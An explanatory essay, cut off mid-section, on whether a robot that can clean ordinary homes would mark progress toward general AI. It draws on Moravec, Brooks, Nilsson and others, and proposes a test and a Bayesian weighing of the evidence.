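# Housecleaning robots as a milestone on the way to general AI

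## What the housecleaning milestone is and where it comes from

The housecleaning milestone is a proposed sign of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). It would be reached when a robot can do routine housecleaning in ordinary homes as well as a person does, with no human controlling it. The milestone is part of a debate about how general AI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, will develop. Some researchers expect general AI to arrive gradually, as systems built for one job come to handle more jobs and less orderly ones. If they are right, a robot cleaner would be a significant step, because cleaning a home involves many jobs that differ from one home to the next.

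### Narrow systems, general AI and unstructured tasks

A robot vacuum is a narrow AI system, meaning one that works on a single task or a small fixed set of tasks. It maps the floor, cleans it and returns to its charger. A human cleaner also vacuums, but picks up the socks first, carries the vacuum upstairs afterwards, and takes care of the bookshelf and blankets along the way. An ordinary disc-shaped robot vacuum can sense the top of a staircase and stop, but it can't go up or down stairs. Making it better at cleaning floors would not enable it to do the human cleaner's other tasks. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, makes the general point that a program may reach superhuman skill at a particular task and still have mastered only one aspect of a problem.

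Definitions of general AI (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence) differ on whether it must include physical abilities. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's forecasting study for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines it as software that can match any human at practically every cognitive task without costing more than the person would. Scrubbing a bath is not obviously a cognitive task, so AI could meet this definition even if people still had to clean every bath. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the goal as autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world, and an agent that cannot cope with a kitchen falls short of that. The housecleaning milestone makes most sense under Brooks's broader definition.

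An unstructured task is one whose objects, layout and order of steps are not fixed in advance. A factory can fix all three, but a household robot has to handle whatever happens to be on the bedroom floor that day. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks used "unstructured environments" for the places where he wanted autonomous robots to do useful work, and homes are a clear example. This lack of structure is one reason a robotics researcher, in Robohub's *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build*, considers household robots considerably harder to make than industrial ones.

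A milestone is an achievement that people agree beforehand to treat as evidence of progress. The Second Thoughts blog post *Toward Better AI Milestones* says a milestone should indicate real economic and social impact, bear directly on the question of interest, and leave no room for degenerate solutions, which meet its wording but miss its purpose. Chess was once used as a proxy for reasoning, and the Turing test for human thinking in general, but such proxies tended to be easier for machines than expected. Housecleaning is real work that people pay for, so it tests housework directly, but it is still only a proxy for general AI, much as chess was for reasoning.

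### The widening view and its sources

On the widening view, general AI develops gradually, with no single moment of invention. Narrow systems take on related tasks, then tasks in less orderly settings, until several machines together, or one alone, can do most of what people do. Its proponents usually add that society would see general AI coming and have time to prepare.

Interviews from 2017 suggest that researchers were far from agreeing on this. The blogger Jeff Kaufman spent most of that July asking people in the field about the risks of smarter-than-human AI. His *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) reports that highly qualified researchers held massively different views on how capable learning systems already were and soon would be. His earlier *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) sorts the opinions into three groups. One group thought general AI was too distant to work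 on usefully. Another wanted a theory of intelligence first. The third thought that general AI might come soon from systems similar to current ones, or that lessons from current systems would carry over, which is the closest of the three to the widening view. In Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei, then at OpenAI, at least left open the possibility that general AI needs only extensions of existing systems and a lot of scaling, and he called this the riskier case.

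By contrast, Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, expected the systems that lead to general AI to look very different from those of the day (Kaufman, *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*, 2017). He thought that if deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had a part in the final design, it would more likely solve specific problems than be a critical component. When Kaufman pressed him on why, they "couldn't make progress there" beyond Wiedenbeck's belief that deep questions about the nature of intelligence remain open. Michael Littman of Brown University also thought many breakthroughs were missing (Kaufman, *Conversation with Michael Littman*, 2017).

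Kaufman's notes on these three conversations do not mention housework. The closest link is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and five co-authors, which Wiedenbeck had looked at beforehand. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, according to Conscious Entities' *Rules for robots* (2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the robot as a thought experiment about what can go wrong when designers define an objective badly, check results too seldom or train on poor data. It does not present the robot as a milestone on the way to general AI.

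The version that includes housecleaning is older and comes from robotics. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University argued in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that robot intelligence could develop as animal intelligence had, in small steps, through a series of commercially viable machines. He wrote that this path "demands no great theories or insights". *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) describes the steps, starting with robot vacuums that learn their way around a home, followed by cleaning robots with arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up, and then larger machines that clear clutter, fetch and store things and mow lawns. In his account, the market gives engineers a reason to improve on each model's reach, strength or skill where it falls short. Moravec expected this process to produce person-sized "universal robots", programmable for almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2020,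 though in 2000 he had put the date at 2010.

After that Moravec counted in generations, each with an animal for comparison and a computing speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second):

- The first universal robots, lizardlike at 10,000 MIPS, handle only the contingencies that their programs cover.
- A mouselike second generation, at 300,000 MIPS, adapts through signals of success and failure, and people can train it.
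- A monkeylike third generation, at 10 million MIPS, rehearses actions in a simulation that includes each object's name, value, proper location and purpose.
- The fourth, humanlike at 300 million MIPS, can abstract and generalise.

Moravec's scheme puts arms that dust and scrub before the first generation of robots. But a robot needs something like the knowledge he reserved for the third generation to return a stray object to where it belongs in a home it has never seen. Doing chores the way a good cleaner does is therefore a late step in his sequence, though still short of general AI.

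Moravec also argued that computers mastered arithmetic decades before chores because long calculation is a recent and awkward human skill, while perception and movement have hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind them. Extrapolating from the retina, he estimated that matching a human brain would take about 100 million MIPS, some 100,000 times the power of a 2003 personal computer. He called the extrapolation risky.

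Brooks came to robot vacuums differently, through a method he began using at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1980s. He built robots out of layers of simple behaviours, each tying sensors closely to motors. A 1993 text in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, describes this method as incrementally building "parallel layers of intelligence". It lists vacuum-cleaning robots among the results, along with one that collected soda cans. In *Peer Review*, Brooks recalls that he first raised the idea of robot vacuums in a memo titled *Achieving Artificial Intelligence through Building Robots*. A reviewer dismissed it as a wandering complaint, and Brooks dropped the vacuum cleaners from the next version. His control method nonetheless led directly to the Roomba, which his company iRobot released in 2002.

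When critics listed what his simple robots could not do, Brooks answered that similar machines with more complex feedback could carry out more sophisticated tasks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks*. His answer is a small example of the widening view. His support for that view is qualified, though, since he later wrote that the recent successes of AI are not at all like the agents he has in mind. Brooks finds it unclear what a generally intelligent agent would have to do, so he has proposed judging by agents that do real work.

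The most direct statement that housecleaning would count towards general AI comes from a magazine article, MIT Technology Review's *The Robot You Want Most Is Far from Reality* (2016). It appeared two months after Elon Musk had named a household-cleaning robot as a primary goal of OpenAI. Ilker Yildirim, a research scientist at MIT, told the magazine that planning and carrying out the cleaning of several rooms, with a variety of tools, would require a machine to understand its surroundings more fully. The article then calls a machine with that level of autonomous decision-making "significant progress toward a genuine artificial intelligence". This sentence is the magazine's own, not a quotation from Yildirim. It claims only progress and is not based on an experiment.

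The coffee test is a similar milestone. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned the prediction into a possible test for general AI, in which the robot has to find the machine and the coffee and work out what the buttons do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists the test alongside earning a university degree and holding down ordinary jobs. Making coffee is a single task with an obvious end, whereas cleaning a house involves many tasks and has no obvious end. Other proposed milestones don't require a body. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), the computer scientist Ernest Davis said he would be impressed by a program that could watch a film and answer questions about it.

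### What a routine clean involves

Vacuuming is one line in the cleaner's job. The table sets out an ordinary visit, leaving aside laundry, windows and ovens.

| Task | Perception | Handling | Planning | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | Recognising scattered, half-hidden objects | Gripping soft, fragile and odd-shaped things | Clearing floors before vacuuming them | What belongs where, and what the owner left out on purpose |
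| Surfaces | Seeing dust, crumbs and stains | Holding a cloth at the right angle and pressure | Moving objects, wiping, putting them back | Which product suits wood or stone |
| Dishes | Telling clean from dirty; seeing clear glass | Holding wet, slippery, breakable items | Emptying the rack or machine before filling it | What must be washed by hand; which leftovers to keep |
| Bathroom | Finding soap scum and hair on shiny surfaces | Scrubbing hard in corners and behind pipes | Leaving cleaner to soak; keeping the toilet cloth apart | Which chemicals must never mix |
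| Floors | Spotting cables, spills and pet mess | Shifting chairs; getting equipment upstairs | Vacuuming before mopping; ending at the door | When to stop |
| Bed | Finding the corners of a crumpled sheet | Stretching and tucking large pieces of cloth | Stripping the bed and fetching linen in order | Whether the sheets need changing |
| Rubbish | Telling waste from belongings | Lifting full bags that may leak | Going round every room; replacing liners | Whether a loose sheet of paper is litter |

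Handling is harder than it looks. Maya Cakmak, a roboticist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that a cleaning robot has to control the tool's angle, pressure, speed, and orientation relative to the dirt. It also has to choose the right tool: a sponge for spilt juice, a feather duster for shelves, a stiff brush for soap scum. Her group was teaching a robot by demonstration, using coloured aquarium crystals as test dirt, and wanted it to apply the motions it was shown to new tools and messes. The robot also had to identify the state of the dirt before and after each attempt, which robots that only move objects don't have to do.

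Perception is difficult for household robots even when nothing is dirty. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, Goldberg, a roboticist, points out that a person can clear a dinner table with one eye shut, while a robot with two cameras still struggles to map where everything is. Instructions are also hard to interpret, because words like "large" are relative. Monash Lens' *When can I get my new household robot?* gives the example of a large mug, which may be smaller than a small vase, so a robot told to "bring the large mug" has to compare mugs with other mugs.

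People who do chores every day don't notice much of the planning involved. A reader of the newsletter General Robots once wrote out the steps for laundry: roam the house for the children's socks, empty the hampers, sort by temperature as the owner prefers, add detergent, set the cycle for that make of washer, move the load to the dryer, and set the dryer. The most serious error on the list may be in the rubbish row. Conscious Entities describes a worry that a robot would throw away the writer's drafts, a mistake that greater dexterity would not prevent.

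### What "as well as a person" leaves open

A competent paid cleaner on a first visit seems the fairest human comparison for the robot. Davidson's wording, "as well as any human", would require it to match the best professional cleaner alive, while residents would be too low a standard, since many clean their own homes rather badly. Professionals also adapt to several unfamiliar flats a week, which is the ability relevant to general AI.

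The home matters as much. A childless couple's new flat is a far easier setting than a family house with a dog, and owners can make any home easier by altering it. Cakmak doubted that household robots could be truly autonomous until people redesigned their houses, for instance by marking long hallways so that a robot can locate itself. She may have been right that this is the quickest way to a useful product, but a robot that depends on such changes has not reached the milestone in an ordinary home.

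How fast the robot must work is less clear. An owner who is out all day may not care whether the job takes two hours or seven, but a cleaning firm would, and so would anyone who adopts Davidson's condition on cost. The milestone should limit the rate of breakages rather than forbid them, since people drop glasses too, though customers may hold robots to a stricter standard. Moravec found that industrial buyers rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or wandered off, but tolerated a failure after six months of good work, which had "earned a sick day".

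Human help can make a robot look far more capable than it is. This help includes teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, and interventions, in which someone takes over, resets the robot or physically frees it. A robot that needs one intervention per visit may be worth buying, but somebody has to be on call for it.

### A working test

Settling these choices in advance guards against changing the standard afterwards. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* describes how the standard for human-level AI seems to rise as machines pass each challenge. Loose wording can also make a milestone too easy to meet. For example, robots met most of a list of everyday challenges far sooner than its author had planned, as he discusses in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

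The following test is this report's own proposal, and other choices would be defensible:

- The home is occupied, nobody has prepared it for the robot, and neither the robot nor its training data has any record of it.
- The resident gives the instructions that a new human cleaner would get, and then leaves.
- Nobody teleoperates the robot or intervenes. Any intervention counts as a failure.
- The time limit, fixed beforehand, is what a paid cleaner needs for all seven tasks in that home.
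- A human cleaner does the same home on another day, from a similar state of disorder. An inspector who does not know who cleaned on which day scores both results, including damage and missing or misplaced belongings.

The inspector has to open the cupboards, because a glance from the doorway wouldn't distinguish a tidied room from one the robot had cleared quickly by pushing every toy and newspaper into a wardrobe.

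The test needs many homes because one good visit would prove little. Even if a robot passed in 26 different homes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be up to about 11 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a household with a weekly clean, that would mean a failed visit roughly every two months.

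## Arguments about whether widening narrow systems leads to general AI

Passing the working test would show that a robot can clean a home. Whether it would also show progress toward general AI depends on how general ability comes about. If ability accumulates job by job, housecleaning adds one fairly demanding job. If general AI needs a different kind of system altogether, engineers could perfect the cleaning robot and be no closer to general AI.

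### Counting the jobs that machines can do

One argument for widening depends on what people mean by human-level AI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would pass when they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and until then progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes financial examiner, geographer, roofer's helper and "Maid and Housekeeping Cleaner". Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

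On this measure, the housecleaning milestone is progress by definition, though it may not count for much. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, says the sample comes from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. If each job counts equally, a robot that mastered housecleaning would raise the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Cleaning would count for far more if jobs were weighted by the number of people who do them.

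The fraction of jobs a machine can do also doesn't show how hard the remaining jobs are. Nilsson later suggested about 80 per cent of jobs as a threshold. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) similarly suggests that the makers of a system that did well on 90 per cent of a list of human competencies could fairly claim to be close to human-level general AI. That follows only if the last 10 per cent is no harder than the rest, but engineers tend to do the easy things first.

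In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson rejects special-purpose systems in favour of "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He did not expect to raise the score by building 1,500 separate machines. But counting jobs gives a collection of specialised machines the same score as one machine that learned to do all the same jobs. In his 2008 slides, Nilsson lists activities that AI researchers had tried to program, such as game playing, theorem proving and speech recognition. He asks whether some combination of these skills would produce human-level AI, but leaves the question open.

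A collection of narrow programs has trouble with tasks that nobody planned for. MIRI used the name "Kludge AI" for a bundle of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and it wouldn't necessarily be able to apply what it learned in one field to another. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, illustrates the difficulty. Moving its technology to insurance would have taken significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of task.

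A bundle could avoid this problem if one of its programs could build new programs on demand. The general ability would then lie in that program, and the time it took to produce a working cleaner would be better evidence of that ability than how well the cleaner mopped.

### Building up from simple robots

Brooks wanted to widen what a single machine could do. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argued that mainstream AI had gone wrong by treating intelligence as the manipulation of symbols, with little connection to the physical world. Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must draw its knowledge from sensors and express its goals in physical action.

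In the conventional design, perception, reasoning and movement are separate parts, and the robot does nothing until several of them work together. In Brooks's design, each part produces some behaviour by itself, so engineers can extend a working robot by adding another part.

His first robot of this type, Allen, had three layers:

- The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, weaker with the square of the distance, and added up the forces to get a direction. It also stopped the robot when something was right in front of it.
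- The middle layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and added that to the avoidance forces, which made the robot wander.
- The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the wandering.

The bottom layer kept running throughout, so Allen could head for the far end of a room and still swerve around obstacles, even though the top layer contained nothing about them.

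Brooks defended this order of work by pointing to when each ability evolved. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can move about and sense its surroundings well enough to survive.

Brooks acknowledged that the same dates fit an opposite reading. Progress may have sped up because symbols had arrived, in which case symbols were the key invention and researchers can start with them. He replied that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a good argument about robots, but it did not show that a machine without a body would reason badly.

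The harder question for Brooks is whether he can keep adding layers. Adams and colleagues quote a warning from Laird and Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the others while still meeting the first ones. Avoiding a chair and deciding whether a sheet of paper is rubbish may be different kinds of problem, and nothing about Allen suggests that adding more layers would enable it to make that decision.

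The commercial history also gives little support to the idea that narrow robots will widen into general ones. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company behind the Roomba had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. Twenty-four years of selling robot vacuums have not produced Moravec's universal robots. Perhaps the money went into better vacuuming because customers would pay for it, but if so, commercial success doesn't automatically lead to robots with wider abilities.

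Brooks no longer seems to think that a few more layers would be enough to reach general AI. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018) discusses the view that general AI is one change of perspective away, as flight was before the Wright brothers worked out how to control an aircraft. Brooks estimated that at least a hundred such changes were missing.

### Missing breakthroughs and the course of language models

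Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. When Kaufman asked him about "prosaic AGI", Littman said he did not think it was possible. The term means general AI built from existing techniques, chiefly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward), without any new understanding of how intelligence works.

According to Kaufman's summary on his blog, jefftk, working with deep learning had lowered Littman's opinion of it. When he tried to replicate results, they often depended on several parameters all being in the right range. He also thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity and expect more raw computation to produce a great deal more of it. In a follow-up email, he wrote that physicists can extrapolate to distant galaxies because they are dealing with physical quantities.

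*Attention Is All You Need* appeared in June 2017, the month before Littman and Kaufman spoke. It introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, notes that he correctly predicted a "next big thing" in AI for 2023 or later but had no idea it would be language models.

Developers trained these models mainly on one task, predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous and varied collection of writing. They did not build a separate translator, summariser and programmer and join them together. Predicting every kind of text rewards all of those skills, and the models acquired them from the same process, improving as developers added data and computation.

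This counts against Littman's argument about extrapolation, because more computation produced far more ability than he thought anyone had grounds to expect. He could answer that the transformer was one of the missing breakthroughs, which would be hard to disprove because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. But even then, the field needed fewer breakthroughs to get this far than "many breakthroughs away" suggests.

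Language models are also evidence against part of the widening view. Its proponents were right that machines would cover more kinds of work over a period of years, in public view, but they were less right about the cause. General systems learned to translate, but they did not grow out of the narrow translation programs of the 2010s.

Still, the transformer was first designed for machine translation, so research on a narrow task gave the broad systems their design, though not their skills. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that many narrow projects, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Developers have also gone back to extending their models' abilities in particular areas by training them further on mathematics and programming problems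 whose answers a computer can check.

If household robots follow the same course, the first robot that can clean a house will come from a model trained on many tasks, and perhaps on many kinds of robot, rather than from the Roomba. The model will learn housecleaning at about the same time as several other jobs. Cleaning a house would then be a better sign of general ability than Brooks's history suggests, because the same model should also manage some similar jobs.

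### Moravec's paradox in 2026

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. The World Economic Forum's *AI*, co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quotes Moravec's version from the 1980s. Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about.

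Nilsson makes the same point in his slides with a humorous chart in which AI grows up backwards. It puts AI at the level of a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970 and a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, with question marks in place of a date for a ten-year-old human.

The contrast had become extreme by late 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the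 Riemann Hypothesis*, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports further computer checks that confirmed it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

Meanwhile, home robots still failed at ordinary chores. Brooks dismissed the humanoid demonstrations of the period as theatre, saying that the "homes" were film sets with wide, clear walkways, no mess and no people around. He is not neutral, since his company's mobile robots work in warehouses and factories, and he has publicly scored his own cautious 2018 predictions every year since 2019. But he knows more than most people about what happens to robots in real homes.

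So Moravec's observation has held up, but his explanation, that machines would need vast computing power to match abilities evolution had refined, is less certain. He estimated the human brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or a hundred trillion instructions a second. A single data-centre AI chip of the 2020s performs roughly a thousand trillion simple operations a second. The two units aren't strictly comparable, but if raw computing power had been the main obstacle, robots would probably be much better by now.

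Another explanation is that mathematics suits the way developers train AI. Models can learn from a great deal of written mathematics. A program like Lean can check a proof automatically, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. Nobody has a comparable archive of how hard people press when they scrub a bath. A person usually has to judge whether the bath is clean, and a robot can break a wine glass if it handles it badly.

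Both explanations predict that the Riemann proof would come before a competent cleaning robot, so the proof can't show which one is right. But if the problem is a shortage of data and feedback, chores could become feasible quite quickly once companies have recorded enough of them or built good enough simulations. If perception and touch are intrinsically harder than reasoning, more recordings will help less.

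Language models also pose a problem for Brooks's evolutionary argument. He expected reason and language to be simple once a system could act in the world, but they turned out to be achievable without that ability. A defender might say that the models got their physical grounding from the people who wrote the text. That may be true, but a machine can still reach advanced mathematics without learning to avoid obstacles, so AI does not have to master housework before intellectual work.

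### Whether general AI requires the milestone

Researchers used to assume that general AI would include physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and have a fight. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that common definitions of general AI stopped including physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

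Google DeepMind's levels, which its researchers proposed in 2023, follow the narrower usage. They rise from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", with separate tracks for narrow and general systems. Systems such as ChatGPT qualified as "Emerging" general AI because they equalled or somewhat exceeded an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must do to count as general. A robot vacuum would belong on the narrow track no matter how well it cleaned.

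OpenAI's charter defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cleaning is economically valuable, but a system could meet this definition without being able to do it. Whether general AI requires the ability to clean houses therefore depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition or test | Place of physical work | Is the milestone necessary? |
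|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's Employment Test | Many of the listed jobs are physical | For a full score, yes; for 80 per cent of jobs, no |
| Brooks's home-care robot | Central to the job | Yes, because the job includes cleaning and tidying |
| OpenAI's charter | Counts if economically valuable | No, if other work makes up "most" |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Excluded | No |

Brooks's entry comes from his proposal to judge general AI by two workers, one with a body and one without. The first is a robot that helps an elderly person keep living at home. Brooks says it has to pick things up and put them away, and know that a used tissue on the floor needs different treatment from a sock. It must also understand a person who is losing words, and decide when to keep an embarrassing accident from the family. The second worker plans a hospital's dialysis ward and needs no body, so only the first would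 have to do any housework.

Failing at physical work doesn't necessarily show a lack of intelligence, which is a better reason than changing fashion for leaving such work out of the criteria for general AI. A person with paralysed arms can't scrub a bath, but nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent. A robot might likewise fail because of clumsy hands rather than poor software.

Teleoperation can show whether a housecleaning robot fails because of its hardware or its AI. If a person controlling the robot from another room can clean the flat with it, the hardware is good enough and the AI is what's lacking. If the person can't do it either, the robot's failure is weak evidence about any kind of AI.

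The definition of general AI also affects how much warning the milestone could give. Proponents of widening usually expect society to see general AI coming. But if the definition covers only cognitive tasks, general AI could arrive before housecleaning robots do, and then help engineers design them. In that case, the robots would come too late to serve as a warning.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, widening narrow systems would never produce general AI, and a housecleaning robot would be just another capable machine. The milestone could still be useful, but people would have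 to judge it by the range of other things the robot could do.

### Whether a successful robot would have to be general

Chess is the standard warning against treating an achievement as sufficient for general AI. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. MIRI points out that they soon added a less often remembered caution that chess might yield to a device as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg, perhaps very simple but supremely effective. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Computers overtook the best players about two decades later, and the caution from Newell and colleagues proved correct.

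Adams and colleagues argue that household tasks are different because programming a robot in advance for every situation would be too expensive. In their version of the coffee test, a robot knocks at a stranger's door, explains itself, finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Its makers could store details of every coffee machine on the market, but could hardly program the movements for every combination of machine, cupboard and worktop. Adams and colleagues conclude that the only reasonably economical way to pass would be to build a robot that can learn, and that such a robot could learn any similar household chore.

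Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist, took nearly the opposite view in an exchange that followed his reply to a survey by Alexander Kruel. People had suggested to him that robot bartenders, fire rescuers and cleaners would need general AI. Ozkural asked whether anyone really wanted a bartender that could solve problems in general relativity while cleaning glasses. He thought the people giving these examples were not considering the engineering requirements of the job.

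Relativity is a poor test of general ability, because most human bartenders can't do it either. The general ability that cleaning might require is coping with unforeseen objects and requests. But Ozkural was right about how engineers work, since a manufacturer has good reason to build the least general machine that customers will accept. His disagreement with Adams and colleagues is essentially about whether a robot that learns chores in general is cheaper than one prepared very thoroughly for cleaning.

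Driverless cars suggest that thorough preparation can work. MIRI's author said in 2013 that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have taken a car like Google's as a sign that general AI had arrived. Google had relied on what he called "cheats", such as mapping roads in great detail beforehand, and mapping the country's roads would once have seemed absurdly expensive too.

A company with enough money could do something similar for housework by recording millions of hours of cleaning. The resulting robot might cope with nearly every home and still be useless at anything else, and the working test would not detect this. Second Thoughts identifies flukes and special-purpose software as the two weaknesses of milestones that reward the first success. The working test guards against flukes by using many unfamiliar homes, but a robot with plenty of special-purpose software could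 still pass without cheating.

Inferring other abilities from one job is much safer for a person than for a robot. Someone who can organise the cleaning of an unfamiliar house can almost certainly also follow a recipe, mind a shop for an hour and explain why a bus was late. Mitchell argues that a machine with a good exam score can't necessarily do what a person with a similar score could do, and the same caution applies to a robot that cleans a kitchen well.

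In an email survey in 2011 and 2012, Kruel asked AI researchers whether they could think of any milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Among four who answered together, Nilsson did not think there was a single one, David Plaisted said it would depend on the interaction of many capabilities, and Peter Bentley said that too many advances were needed to describe. Only Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in knowledge representation, named a milestone: reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old.

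It is difficult to say when machines met Levesque's condition. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly exceeded the human score on SQuAD, a test in which a program finds the answer to a question within a short passage. If that counts, his five years ran out in January 2023 without human-level AI. But a ten-year-old does much more with a story than locate a phrase. Language models that could discuss an unfamiliar text at length were in wide use by 2023, and counting from then puts the deadline in 2028.

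Judged by the later date, his milestone looks much better than chess, because the systems that reached it soon became very broad. But three years later, they still had not led to a robot that could clean a house unsupervised.

### How much the milestone should change anyone's mind

A housecleaning robot can be evidence that general AI is near even if it is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for general AI. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the robot would be if general AI were near than if it were not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this precise. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

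Suppose that "near" means within ten years, and that someone gives general AI a 20 per cent chance of being near. Suppose also that a robot has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the milestone in the next few years if general AI is near, and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. Now imagine 100 possible worlds that fit these beliefs:

- General AI is near in 20 of them, and the robot arrives in 12 of those 20.
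- General AI is not near in the other 80, and the robot arrives in 24 of those.

The robot therefore arrives in 36 worlds, and general AI is near in 12 of the 36. Seeing the robot should raise this person's estimate from 20 to 33 per cent. As a formula:

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.33

Now suppose that a specialised route exists, such as the enormous archive of cleaning recordings, and that it raises the chance of getting the robot when general AI is not near from 30 to 55 per cent. The robot then arrives in 44 of the 80 worlds where general AI is not near. General AI is near in 12 of the 56 worlds where the robot arrives, or about 21 per cent. The robot cleans as well as before, but its arrival raises the estimate by little more than one percentage point.

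That version is slightly too harsh, since a specialised route would presumably also help if general AI is near. If it raises the first chance from 60 to 80 per cent, the answer becomes 27 per cent. The comparison between the two chances matters more than the precise figure. The Roomba is the extreme case, because its success was about equally likely whether general AI was near or far. The sale of 55 million robots should therefore not change the estimate.

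By the same reasoning, the estimate should fall if no robot reaches the milestone in that time. With the original figures, it should fall from 20 to 12.5 per cent, but only to about 18 per cent if the specialised route is put at 55 per cent and the first chance stays at 60.

A cleaning robot that turned out to be good at other things would be much stronger evidence that general AI is near. Suppose that, after a short explanation, it could also cook a simple meal, put up a shelf and pack a suitcase, although its makers had prepared it for none of these. If we assume this combination has a 30 per cent chance if general AI is near and a 5 per cent chance if it is not, it occurs in 6 of the 20 worlds where general AI is near and 4 of the other 80. Seeing it would therefore raise the estimate from 20 to 60 per cent. The inspector in the working test could learn more about general AI by giving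 the robot a flat-pack shelf to assemble than by checking a second bathroom.

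## Controlled trials of broadly trained robots in unfamiliar homes

Several companies and laboratories now train household robots on many tasks at once, and in 2025 and 2026 they published trials that measured how much this helps. The trials test transfer, meaning success in homes, with objects or on tasks that were not in the training data. Reaching the housecleaning milestone mostly requires transfer to new homes and objects, because the chores are much the same everywhere. Transfer to new tasks is better evidence about general AI.

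### From an instruction to a movement

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a worded instruction and produces movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one such model in detail. They work at the company Physical Intelligence, and their robot is a wheeled machine with two arms and simple grippers. Suppose that it is standing in an unfamiliar kitchen and someone tells it to "put the dishes in the sink":

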